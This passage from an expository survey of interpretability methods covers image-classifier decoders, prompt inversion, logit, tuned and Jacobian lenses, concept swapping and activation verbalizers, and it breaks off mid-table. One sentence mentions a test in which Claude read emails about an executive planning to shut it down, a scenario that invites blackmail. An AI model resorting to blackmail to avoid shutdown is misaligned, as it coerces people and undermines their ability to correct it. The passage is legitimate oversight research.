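Schneider and Vlachos explain the expected difference using the example of a layer that can hold only one number. If images vary a lot in one feature and a little in another, an autoencoder will keep the first, because that reduces the total error most. A classifier whose labels depend on the second feature will keep that one instead, so its reconstructions will be less accurate overall but more accurate in the feature the label depends on.

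They tested this on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100), using a VGG and a ResNet classifier. With handbags, the reference preserved shades of grey that VGG's last layer lost. Both lost fine texture, so only the missing greys can be attributed to the classifier. In another example, ResNet mistook a 9 for a 7. Three layers from the end, the reconstruction still looked more like a 9, but its loop was not quite closed. The gap widened in the next layer, and by the last layer the reconstruction looked like a 7.

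To check that the pictures reflect the classifier, Schneider and Vlachos trained new classifiers from scratch on the reconstructions. If ClaDec's pictures emphasise what matters for the label, a classifier trained on them should beat one trained on the reference's pictures, even though the latter are closer to the originals. Some of the results for VGG are:

| Images | Layer, counted from the end | Error of ClaDec's pictures | Error of reference's pictures | Accuracy after training on ClaDec's | Accuracy after training on reference's |
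|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 5th | 0.038 | 0.002 | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| Clothing | 3rd | 0.062 | 0.013 | 92.0% | 91.9% |
| Clothing | last | 0.240 | 0.038 | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| Objects | 5th | 0.08 | 0.01 | 49% | 43% |
| Objects | 3rd | 0.13 | 0.05 | 43% | 37% |
| Objects | last | 0.16 | 0.12 | 31% | 37% |

Across both networks and all three data sets, ClaDec's pictures produced a more accurate classifier than the reference's in 23 of 30 comparisons, often by less than a percentage point. At the last layer, the reference's pictures did better for clothing and objects. The gap was largest for ResNet on objects, where accuracy was 38.9% with ClaDec's pictures and 50.8% with the reference's. Schneider and Vlachos note that the last layer has few dimensions and that its reconstructions are often blurry or show a different-looking member of the same class.

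An optional second term in the decoder's training loss pushes the pictures further toward the classifier:

(1 − α)·‖x − x̂‖² + α·Loss(C(x̂), y)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, C is the frozen classifier and y is the true label. At α = 0 the decoder is trained only to produce a picture that resembles the original, and at α = 1 only to produce one that the classifier labels correctly. For VGG on the clothing images, raising α from 0 to 0.9 increased the reconstruction error from 7.49 to 8.35 (on a different scale from the table) and the new classifier's accuracy from 88.2% to 90.1%. At α = 1 the error was 285.5 and people could no longer recognise the pictures, but accuracy was still 90.3%.

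This accuracy measures how much information about the true label the pictures carry, although Schneider and Vlachos treat it as a measure of fidelity. An explanation of a wrong decision should reflect the label the classifier chose, but both the check and the second loss term use the correct label. A high α could therefore make the classifier's mistakes look more sensible than they were.

The reference doesn't show where replacement details come from, either. In reconstructions of one CIFAR-100 photograph of a Black girl, the hair changed to a more common style between the fourth and third layers from the end, and the skin became lighter in the next layer. The reconstruction from the last layer showed a white woman, and the classifier got the label wrong. Schneider and Vlachos infer that the classifier did not use the less common features to identify her. The reference shows that those features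 were lost in the classifier's layers, but the new hair and skin are probably the decoder's average over its training images, so they don't show that the classifier represented her as white.

Blurred and blended reconstructions can be informative. When the decoder received only 2% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, it produced faint overlays of several classes, such as sneakers and trousers. These overlays showed which classes the neurons failed to distinguish.

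Training also made the input harder to reconstruct from the layer. The error was 5.4 for an untrained classifier, rose to 6.6 after four passes through the data, and fell only to 6.1 after 64, while the reference stayed at about 3.3. Random layers mix their inputs indiscriminately, whereas a trained classifier discards details that don't help it predict labels. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a layer has learned anything, just as Alain and Bengio found for probes on untrained networks.

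ClaDec needs training images similar to the classifier's, though not their labels, and setting it up takes about as many resources as training the classifier. Laypeople can at least understand its pictures. When 59 volunteers, most of whom had never heard of deep learning's inner workings, described how the pictures differed from the originals, Schneider and Vlachos judged 98% of the descriptions valid.

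### Showing each layer on the original photograph

Schneider and Vlachos also compared ClaDec with Grad-CAM, a popular way to make saliency maps from a layer's feature maps. Grad-CAM gives each feature map A_k a weight w_k, the average sensitivity of the class score to that map, and adds the weighted maps together. They covered parts of each image with a grey square in 16 positions. For ClaDec, a position counted as important if covering it changed the reconstruction there. For VGG's last layer on clothing images, the classifier's accuracy was 78.3% with ClaDec's most important square covered and 90.7% with its least important one covered. Grad-CAM showed no difference, because that layer no longer has a spatial grid. On ResNet's third-from-last layer for CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM did far better, with a gap of 10.5 points compared with 0.4 for ClaDec. In early layers, ClaDec's measure sometimes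 rated a plain white background as important, because turning white to grey is a big change.

An ordinary Grad-CAM map merges everything the layer responds to. Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, split it into parts and repeated this at each layer. They discarded feature maps with little or no positive weight, grouped those that highlighted the same region, and merged each group into one saliency map. Because

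Σ w_k·A_k = Σ W_i·M_i

where W_i is the total weight of group i and M_i is its weighted average map, the parts still add up to the Grad-CAM map of the retained feature maps. For 50 photographs and the last nine convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network, this gave 1,954 maps, or about four per layer. The weight became more concentrated with depth. In the first of these layers, 53% of the feature maps remained and held 70% of the weight, while in the last, 15% held 78%.

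To name the maps, 210 players of an online game saw only the highlighted part of a photograph, guessed the class, and typed the features that had helped them. For a church, the final layer's most important label was "steeple", followed by features such as "cross" and "roof". Reading the labelled maps as a sequence of steps requires caution, because a map shows where a group of channels responds, while its label records what helped a person guess. In an earlier layer of the church example, one map lay mostly over the sky, but players still named the steeple or cross. In a survey, 165 people rated the full display significantly more informative than Grad-CAM, LIME and another common method, SHAP, but not significantly better than Grad-CAM on the other four qualities, such as understandability.

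### How much the answer depends on the decoder

Since then, researchers have tried to measure more precisely how much information individual layers lose. Spiridonov and colleagues reconstructed each layer's own input instead of the photograph. They took the patch of numbers that a convolutional layer reads at one position, ran the layer on it, and fitted a linear decoder to recover the patch from the output. Their score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean.

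In seven of nine image classifiers, the score fell from about 1 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. Depth often explained the loss poorly. In ResNet-50, for example, layers that expand the number of channels lost almost nothing, however deep they were. Compression, the number of directions in which the patches really vary divided by the number of channels the layer outputs, predicted the score more consistently. Compared with random weights, training raised recovery in some networks and lowered it in others.

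More flexible decoders kept recovering more from the compressed layers, so Spiridonov and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds. Results for a vision transformer also depend on the decoder. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) passed intermediate activations from a 48-block model to an image generator trained on the model's final output. The pictures began to resemble the original photographs only around block 30, but earlier blocks may still have contained the photographs' content in a form the generator hadn't learned to use.

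### Recovering a language model's prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that language models lose nothing at all. They prove that, with probability 1, any two different prompts give a transformer different final-layer activations at the last token. The function from prompts to activations is then injective, or one-to-one. The proof has three steps:

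1. Take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's parameters. Because the model's components are smooth (technically, real-analytic), this function is either zero for every choice of parameters or zero only on a set so thin that random parameters have no chance of landing in it.
2. Rule out the first possibility by constructing one model that separates the prompts. If they differ at an early token, for example, let an attention head copy that token to the last position.
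3. Show that gradient descent can't squeeze the range of possible parameters into the thin set, so training preserves the result.

There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this covers all of them at once. The collisions between distinct inputs in the tiny network don't contradict this, because that network uses a ReLU, which isn't smooth, and accepts a continuous range of inputs.

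Commercial models depart from these assumptions. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to other layers and optimisers but notes that it doesn't cover common training shortcuts, such as clipping and low-precision updates. Experiments therefore matter more for real models. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found no collisions in any model or layer, counting activations less than 0.000001 apart as a collision. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. von Strauss attributes most of this growth to activations getting longer with depth, since the distances stay roughly stable once he corrects for length. He found a few collisions, mainly in deeper layers, when he rounded the activations to 4 bits, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues found none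 when they rounded the weights to 4 bits.

They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at every token position in one layer, so anyone who stores these activations is in effect storing the user's text. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces it. With that token fixed, it does the same for the second position, and so on. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token in 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when trying tokens in random order.

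Recovering the prompt from the last activation alone is much harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave it to future work. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, describes SIPIT as if it already did this. According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), transformers are not invertible for arbitrary vectors but are invertible for real token sequences, though in practice they count as invertible only if someone can find the inverse.

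### What it means for a layer to contain something

If the last token's activation identifies the whole prompt, then at every layer the theorem covers, it contains every fact that follows from the prompt. The statement "layer 12 contains the number of i's in the word" would also be true of layer 3 and of an untrained model.

A layer can easily contain something in this sense. If three yes-or-no facts have the weights 0.31, 0.47 and 0.92, and we add up the weights of the true ones, all eight possible totals are different, so the total contains all three facts. For example, a total of 1.23 means that the first and third facts are true and the second is false. But no single cut-off separates the totals for which the second fact is true (0.47, 0.78, 1.39 and 1.70) from those for which it is false (0, 0.31, 0.92 and 1.23), so a linear probe for that fact would fail.

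Measuring information in bits doesn't help much. The standard measure, mutual information, is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) explains that the mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers can be infinite for continuous inputs, and constant or otherwise uninformative for finite data sets.

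A useful claim therefore has to specify who or what can extract the information and how precisely the activations are stored. For example, "A linear probe recovers the letter count with 80% accuracy" can be true of one layer and false of another. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the information is not missing when a probe fails, which is right in their sense of the word. But the information may be hard for both the probe and later layers to use, like the lion in Alain and Bengio's image file.

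Recovering the prompt also doesn't reveal which parts of the activation the model uses. Bell found the 128 directions in a middle layer along which small changes most affected the model's loss. They accounted for about as much of the distance between prompts as any 128 directions would. Deleting them from Mistral 7B's activations barely changed its next-token probabilities (a divergence of 0.06 nats, where 0 means identical), while keeping only those directions ruined its predictions. GPT-2 models showed the reverse pattern. In the larger models, where Bell used only 200 examples, the directions varied with the examples chosen. Even so, the directions in which small changes most affect a prediction, the directions the prediction depends on, and the directions that identify the prompt may all be different.

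## Reading a layer in the model's own output vocabulary

A transformer's unembedding turns its final vector into words. Researchers can also apply it to the residual stream at earlier layers, either directly or after some correction, and a method that does this is called a lens. For one position at one layer, a lens produces a ranked list of tokens, such as "spider", "legs", "web". Unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples, because the vocabulary supplies the labels.

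### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens treats the activation at layer l as if it were the final one:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U·norm(h_l))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the rescaling the model always applies before it, and logits are the scores before the softmax. Because the stream is a running sum, the result is what the model would predict if every layer after l added nothing. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in 2020.

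*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the lens gives vague continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The model may well have represented the spider before layer 26, but in a direction that the unembedding doesn't associate with the word. Later layers both add facts to the stream and move information from one direction to another, and the unembedding fits only the final arrangement. The logit lens therefore works less well on earlier layers, where more of this rearranging is still to come. The image generator described in the last section, which was trained on a vision transformer's final output, may have failed on the first 30 blocks for the same reason.

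The tuned lens, which Belrose and others introduced in 2023, adds a translation step:

tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U·norm(A_l·h_l + b_l))

For each layer l, training chooses a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l that bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the full model's final probabilities. The lens therefore predicts the output well from any depth, but running the model to the end already gives that output. The model's intermediate computations are more interesting, but the lens isn't trained to reveal them.

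Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude models. In one of their prompts, the model reaches the answer "red" by way of Mars. They number layers by percentage of depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way up. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" lower on the list if it appeared at all. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments like "vah" and "valea".

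The tuned lens is even less informative in the first third of the model. Its matrix A_l does almost nothing there. It predicts better than the logit lens at these depths because of b_l, which is the same for every input, and its predictions barely depend on the activation.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a third lens, which measures the effect of an activation instead of fitting a prediction to it. If we change the activation at layer l very slightly, the final vectors at the same position and at later positions shift slightly too. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, records how much each final coordinate shifts for each coordinate of h_l. The Jacobian lens uses the average of this matrix:

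J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U·norm(J_l·h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this is the logit lens again. To compute J_l, the researchers:

1. Ran the model on an ordinary text of 128 tokens and saved the stream at every layer.
2. Used backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives in training, to find how each final coordinate responds to each coordinate of the earlier layers.
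3. Averaged the results over the positions in the text.
4. Repeated this for 1,000 texts and averaged again.

The result is one fixed matrix per layer. Ten texts were enough for this lens to outperform the other two. The researchers stopped at the second-to-last layer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they mainly studied, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

A toy stream with three coordinates shows how the lenses differ. Suppose that layer l records a spider by setting the third coordinate to 1, while the unembedding takes the score for "spider" from the first coordinate and the score for "eight" from the second. The later layers do two things. They copy the third coordinate into the first, and they put a 4 in the second if the third is above one half. The activation (0, 0, 1) then becomes (1, 4, 1), and the model answers "eight". Leaving out the rescaling, the lenses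 give:

| Lens | Score for "spider" | Score for "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned lens | 1 | 4 |
| Jacobian lens | 1 | 0 |

The logit lens reads two coordinates that are still empty. The tuned lens is trained on examples where "eight" always appears with a spider, so it predicts "eight". The Jacobian lens measures what changes when the 1 becomes 1.01. The copy in the first coordinate grows by 0.01, but the second coordinate stays at 4 because the third coordinate was already above one half.

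Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives much the same explanation in one of three invited commentaries, published together as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A tiny change doesn't trigger the further steps that the model would take from a concept, so the readout doesn't include them. This depends on the shape of the data. If activations followed a bell curve, the average derivative would equal the slope of a least-squares fit, by Stein's lemma. In the toy example, the two differ because the spider is either fully present or absent.

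The averaging has a separate purpose, which is to isolate the effect a direction has across texts of all kinds. Suppose that in one text out of a hundred, the later layers respond gradually, and a small increase in "spider" raises "eight" three times as fast as it raises "spider". A derivative from that text alone would put "eight" first. Averaged with 99 texts like the one above, the scores are 1 for "spider" and 0.03 for "eight". For many concepts, the effect that remains after averaging is to make the model more likely to output the concept's name at some point.

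"At some point" is important because a concept is often useful long before the model would mention it. In Nanda's example, a sentence begins "Michael Jordan". The next word is unlikely to be "basketball", but that word may well come up later, and a lens that includes later positions can detect this. Based on the variants that Gurnee and colleagues tested, Nanda attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to those later positions.

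Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as a planned rhyme or the step between two facts. The Jacobian lens ranked the concept higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, though only slightly higher than the logit lens on two of them. The tuned lens came last. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, while the Jacobian lens was worse at this than the logit lens through most of the network.

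### A calculation during copying

In the clearest example, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while evaluating 3² − 2. Gurnee and colleagues read the stream at the token "ook" in the copied word "crookedly". The next token is "edly", so the output at that point has nothing to do with arithmetic.

The Jacobian lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at the lower readable layers, then "nine" (3²) at higher layers, and then "seven" (9 − 2) along with "answer" and "equals" at still higher ones. In the last few layers, its output switched to "edly". The logit lens also found "nine" and "seven", but it did not find "arithmetic" or "math" in the lower layers.

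The "seven" is good evidence that the model evaluated the expression, but weaker evidence that it did so because of the instruction to calculate. In a larger test with many expressions and concepts, the target almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it. Mentioning it, with no instruction to think about it, brought it to the top of the list on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little, and telling the model not to think about it also made little difference, though calling it irrelevant did reduce its appearances. The criterion was generous, since a trial counted if the target came first at any layer and any position.

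### Where the readouts make sense

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92 it gives recognisable concepts, and above that it gives the next token. Gurnee and colleagues base these boundaries on several measurements that change at similar depths:

- The scores become concentrated on a few tokens at around layer 38. Before that, their distribution looks close to random.
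- The same token starts to stay at the top of the list from one position to the next. This persistence disappears again in the final layers.
- The directions that the lens assigns to different tokens spread out. In the early layers they are squeezed into a small part of the space.
- Agreement with the model's next token stays low through the middle layers and jumps near the end.

All of these measurements come from the lens, so they could reflect the lens failing in early layers rather than a change in the model. To check, the researchers blended the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They then measured, without the lens, how far the resulting activation lay along the line between the activations for the two unblended countries. In early layers, its position followed the proportions of the blend. From about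 layer 38, it stayed close to one country's activation or the other's, and switched abruptly when the blend passed a threshold.

So something in the model does change at that depth, but this doesn't settle whether the earlier layers contain concepts that a better lens could reveal. Gurnee and colleagues leave that question open.

The useful range also varies between models. *J-Space* reports that on the spider prompt in Gemma, the Jacobian lens first showed "Spiders" at layer 21 of 34 and ranked it first from layer 22 to 24, after which the list shifted to words like "legs" and "claws". Layer 21 is several layers before the logit lens showed the spider, but still more than halfway up the model. In Qwen 3.6 27B, another open model, Nanda found less distinct boundaries, and the middle range seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands.

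### Swapping one concept for another

The Jacobian lens is based on the effects of tiny changes. Bell's experiments in the last section showed that a model may not need the directions most sensitive to such changes, so establishing that the model uses what the lens shows requires a larger intervention.

Each token has its own direction at each layer, given by one row of the matrix W_U·J_l. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows lens vectors. To exchange a concept s for another concept t, they put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

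c = V⁺·h and h_new = h + V·(c_swapped − c)

The pseudoinverse V⁺ finds the amounts of v_s and v_t that together best account for h, and c_swapped holds those amounts in reverse order. For example, if v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.6, 0.8, 5), then h contains 3 of v_s, 1 of v_t and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). The swap makes this 1 of v_s and 3 of v_t and leaves the remainder unchanged, so h_new = (2.8, 2.4, 5). Taking the dot product of h with each vector would have given 3.6 and 2.8 instead of 3 and 1, because the vectors overlap and each product would include part of the other concept.

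In the first test, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as sports, and then name it in one word. When the model was about to say "Soccer", exchanging the soccer and rugby vectors at every token position made it say "Rugby". The replacements came from outside the model's ten most likely answers, and 88% of swaps moved the replacement into the top five.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because lens vectors are by definition the directions that make a model output particular words. So the researchers also derived a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into two parts: the closest match they could build by adding positive amounts of 16 lens vectors, and the remainder.

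The first part lies in the J-space, the set of all vectors that a small number of lens vectors (usually 25 at most) can produce in this way. The limit is essential because a vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions. Without it, the J-space would include almost every activation.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Replacement reached the top five |
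|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | not applicable | 88% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| Part outside the J-space | about 93% | 5% |

When the researchers also held the relevant lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer, the 5% fell to zero. So even the small effect of the outside part came from later layers copying the concept back into the J-space. Because they scaled both parts to the same length before swapping, the table shows that the direction inside the J-space is far more effective for its length. It does not show that this part, with only 6–7% of the variance, would produce a 59% success rate at its natural size.

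Two-step questions are a harder test, because the swapped word is not the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap made the new answer the first choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along vectors from the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded substantially less often.

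Gurnee and colleagues repeated the split for these questions, using vectors averaged from prompts that imply the same unspoken concept in different ways. On 90 questions, swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer 61% of the time, and swapping the part outside changed it 28% of the time. The second rate fell to 6% when the concept's lens coordinates were held at their normal values.

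Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has the number. If swapping the animals altered the answer directly, because the "spider" vector contains some "eight", both swaps should work at the same layers.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates how widely a model can reuse one concept. The same swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the full experiment, which also covered months, animals and numbers, swapping concepts produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly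 present in the lens's readout, so either the model handles small numbers elsewhere or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

### Tests on an open model

With two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 texts to compute the lens. Their results were mixed:

- Finding and swapping intermediate concepts worked on multilingual prompts and on words with typing errors.
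- Swapping the item that the model was about to name had a weak effect in the right direction.
- Instructions to hold something in mind had a moderate effect on the readout.
- The tests on planned rhymes and on arithmetic failed, though Nanda allows that his team may have made mistakes or that Qwen may be too weak.
- On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always had more.

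The last result may have a simpler explanation. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could combine a general direction for French things with one for capital cities and get Paris without identifying France. Swapping "France" would then work because it also shifts everything else French, including Paris. In Claude, the difference in depth between the two kinds of swap is evidence against this explanation, but Nanda found that both kinds were about equally effective on some of the Qwen prompts. He suspects that his questions were too easy to require two steps.

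Nanda still considers the core claims replicated. The multilingual and typing-error results support that, but the evidence for multi-step reasoning comes mainly from Claude, where Anthropic's own researchers chose the prompts. Others can check it without much computing time. Nanda's team computed a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight graphics processors, using only four texts, although they did little to verify its quality.

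### Concepts that appear without being used, and the reverse

The lens can show a concept that the model doesn't use for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language, and set it various tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all of them, so the readouts alone could not show which tasks depended on the word. Replacing it with "French" made the model call the passage French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still noticed a French sentence the researchers had inserted.

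A model can also use information that the readout doesn't show. To continue a text with lines of even width, a model has to count the characters in each line. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the lines were, number tokens appeared at 20 positions in one of the passages, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The count was available in both cases, but the lens could show it only when the model had to state it or reason with it.

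These experiments suggest that the model uses the J-space mostly for reporting and for combining facts as the prompt specifies, while routine text prediction relies on other directions. Ablation results support this. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors, except those for the model's ten most likely next tokens. Doing this across the most layers tested cut accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice exams and on judging whether a text is positive or negative barely changed. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered immediately, presumably because the written steps replaced those it would otherwise have kept in the residual stream.

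Anthropic's description of this as deleting the J-space entirely is too strong, because the procedure removes only ten vectors per position in a limited range of layers. The division of tasks is also partly a matter of definition. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't. They liken the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious access in people, and the invited commentators disagree about how far the comparison holds.

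### What a ranked list of tokens leaves out

A lens can only show concepts as single tokens from the model's vocabulary. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Blackmail appeared in the readout only as "black". A concept like "prompt injection" appears as two entries that a reader has to combine. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected short passages that end just before the word would occur, averaged the activations at that point, and adjusted for how activations usually vary. This lens shows "blackmail" as one word, and it works about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, and someone still has to choose the words in advance.

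What the Jacobian lens can show therefore depends partly on which phrases happen to have their own tokens. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team noticed that tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" tended to appear after ambiguous lines, such as one that could be either prose or verse. Steering against these tokens made Qwen worse at recognising what kind of text it was reading. Given the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it praised the nutritional value of eggs. However, removing the tokens' directions had little effect, and Nanda calls the findings preliminary. If English-speaking models represent the same thing, a lens with an English vocabulary would probably miss it.

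The list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a spider with eight legs or eight spiders, and the scores don't show which. Some readouts make no sense, even in the middle layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise or concepts they failed to recognise. Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and would use it to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour, and other methods to confirm them.

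The lens leaves most of the activation unexplained. In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors are typically active above chance, and together they account for at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions would explain. Many of them overlap in meaning, so they represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared anywhere in the middle layers at a given moment, and one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists among the commentators, suggest treating the whole list as a single state of mind.

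The top of the list also omits much of the information in the scores. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed pictures to three models that process both images and text, and asked them to say in one word whether a certain object was present. They then trained probes to recover other facts about the picture from the residual stream, the tuned lens's scores at every layer, and the model's final scores.

The probes recovered almost everything from the residual stream, including the number of objects in the background. With only the final scores for "Yes" and "No", they recovered mainly things that could change the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. But with the tuned lens's scores for just two tokens at every layer, they recovered much of the information about the picture, including details that the question hadn't asked about. With a larger set of final scores, they recovered similar details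 about the object the question asked about. If the question was about a blue sphere, for example, they also recovered its size and material.

A readout whose top word is "Yes" can therefore contain a description of the sphere in small differences between the scores, which no person would notice. This is a privacy risk, since many commercial models let users see their top 20 final scores. It also makes lenses harder to use as explanations. A classifier trained on the scores may succeed because of information that the ranked words don't show, so its accuracy isn't evidence that a person would learn the same thing from reading those words.

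## Describing activations in sentences

A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as part of its input and describes that activation in prose. Language models are good at writing sentences, and a sentence can show how its words relate to each other, unlike the list of tokens a lens produces.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

The simplest verbalizer is a second copy of the model itself, with no extra training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, work like this:

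1. Run the target model on a text and save the activation h at one layer, usually at the last token.
2. Start a second run on an interpretation prompt, such as "The name of the city is".
3. At a chosen layer and position in that run, replace the model's own vector with h.
4. Let the model continue writing.

If the activation h comes from the end of a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, a good continuation is "Paris". This is patching, as in the first section, but used to read the activation rather than to measure its effect on an answer. It can work without training because the second copy of the model processes the vector as if it had computed the vector itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) treats the logit lens and the tuned lens as special cases of Patchscopes.

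The result depends heavily on which layer h is inserted into. Researchers usually test Patchscopes by inserting h into every layer in turn and counting a success if any of the outputs contains the right answer. This rule is generous, because someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which output to believe. Under it, Li and colleagues got Llama 3.1 8B to name a country's currency 31% of the time. When they took h from a single layer and inserted it into a single layer, the model did so 11% of the time.

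### Models trained to answer questions

Training makes verbalizers much better, but it requires examples with known answers. LatentQA, which Pan and others introduced in 2024, gets them from artificial conversations in which a hidden instruction gives the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. Each conversation comes with questions and answers about the trait. The verbalizer receives activations from the conversation together with a question, and learns to produce the answer.

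Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to verbalizers meant to answer any question about an activation. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, each activation v is added to the oracle's own vector h at its placeholder:

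h_new = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖

The scaling gives both vectors the same length. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), then h has length 5, v shrinks to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9).

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about hidden instructions, taken from LatentQA.
- Seven existing classification data sets turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true.
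- Context prediction, in which the oracle sees the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 of the tokens before or after them. Any text provides unlimited examples of this kind.

All these labels come from the text that the target model was given, or from facts about that text. Nobody knows what else an activation contains, so nobody can write labels for it. Researchers hope that a verbalizer trained on information people can check will generalise to the rest of the activation's contents.

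Poor labels can also teach a verbalizer to guess. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that many LatentQA questions were about prompt details that the activations might not hold. They replaced these with questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations from that part. The new questions raised the verbalizer's score on the researchers' own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and several other changes raised it to 0.435.

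The oracles still often produce made-up answers. One simple remedy is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Bauer and colleagues tried this on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases in which at least 8 of 10 answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

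### Whether a verbalizer needs the activation

A verbalizer may answer questions from its own knowledge rather than the target model's. Suppose the target model reads a sentence about Japan, and the verbalizer is asked which currency the country uses. The verbalizer could recover the word "Japan" from the activation and supply "yen" itself. The answer would be right even if the target model had never learned the name of the currency. Li and colleagues call information privileged if it is accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model, and they tested whether verbalizers convey such information.

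They first tried removing the activations altogether. They gave an ordinary model the text and the question, and compared its answers with the verbalizers' on six kinds of fact, such as currencies and athletes' sports:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |
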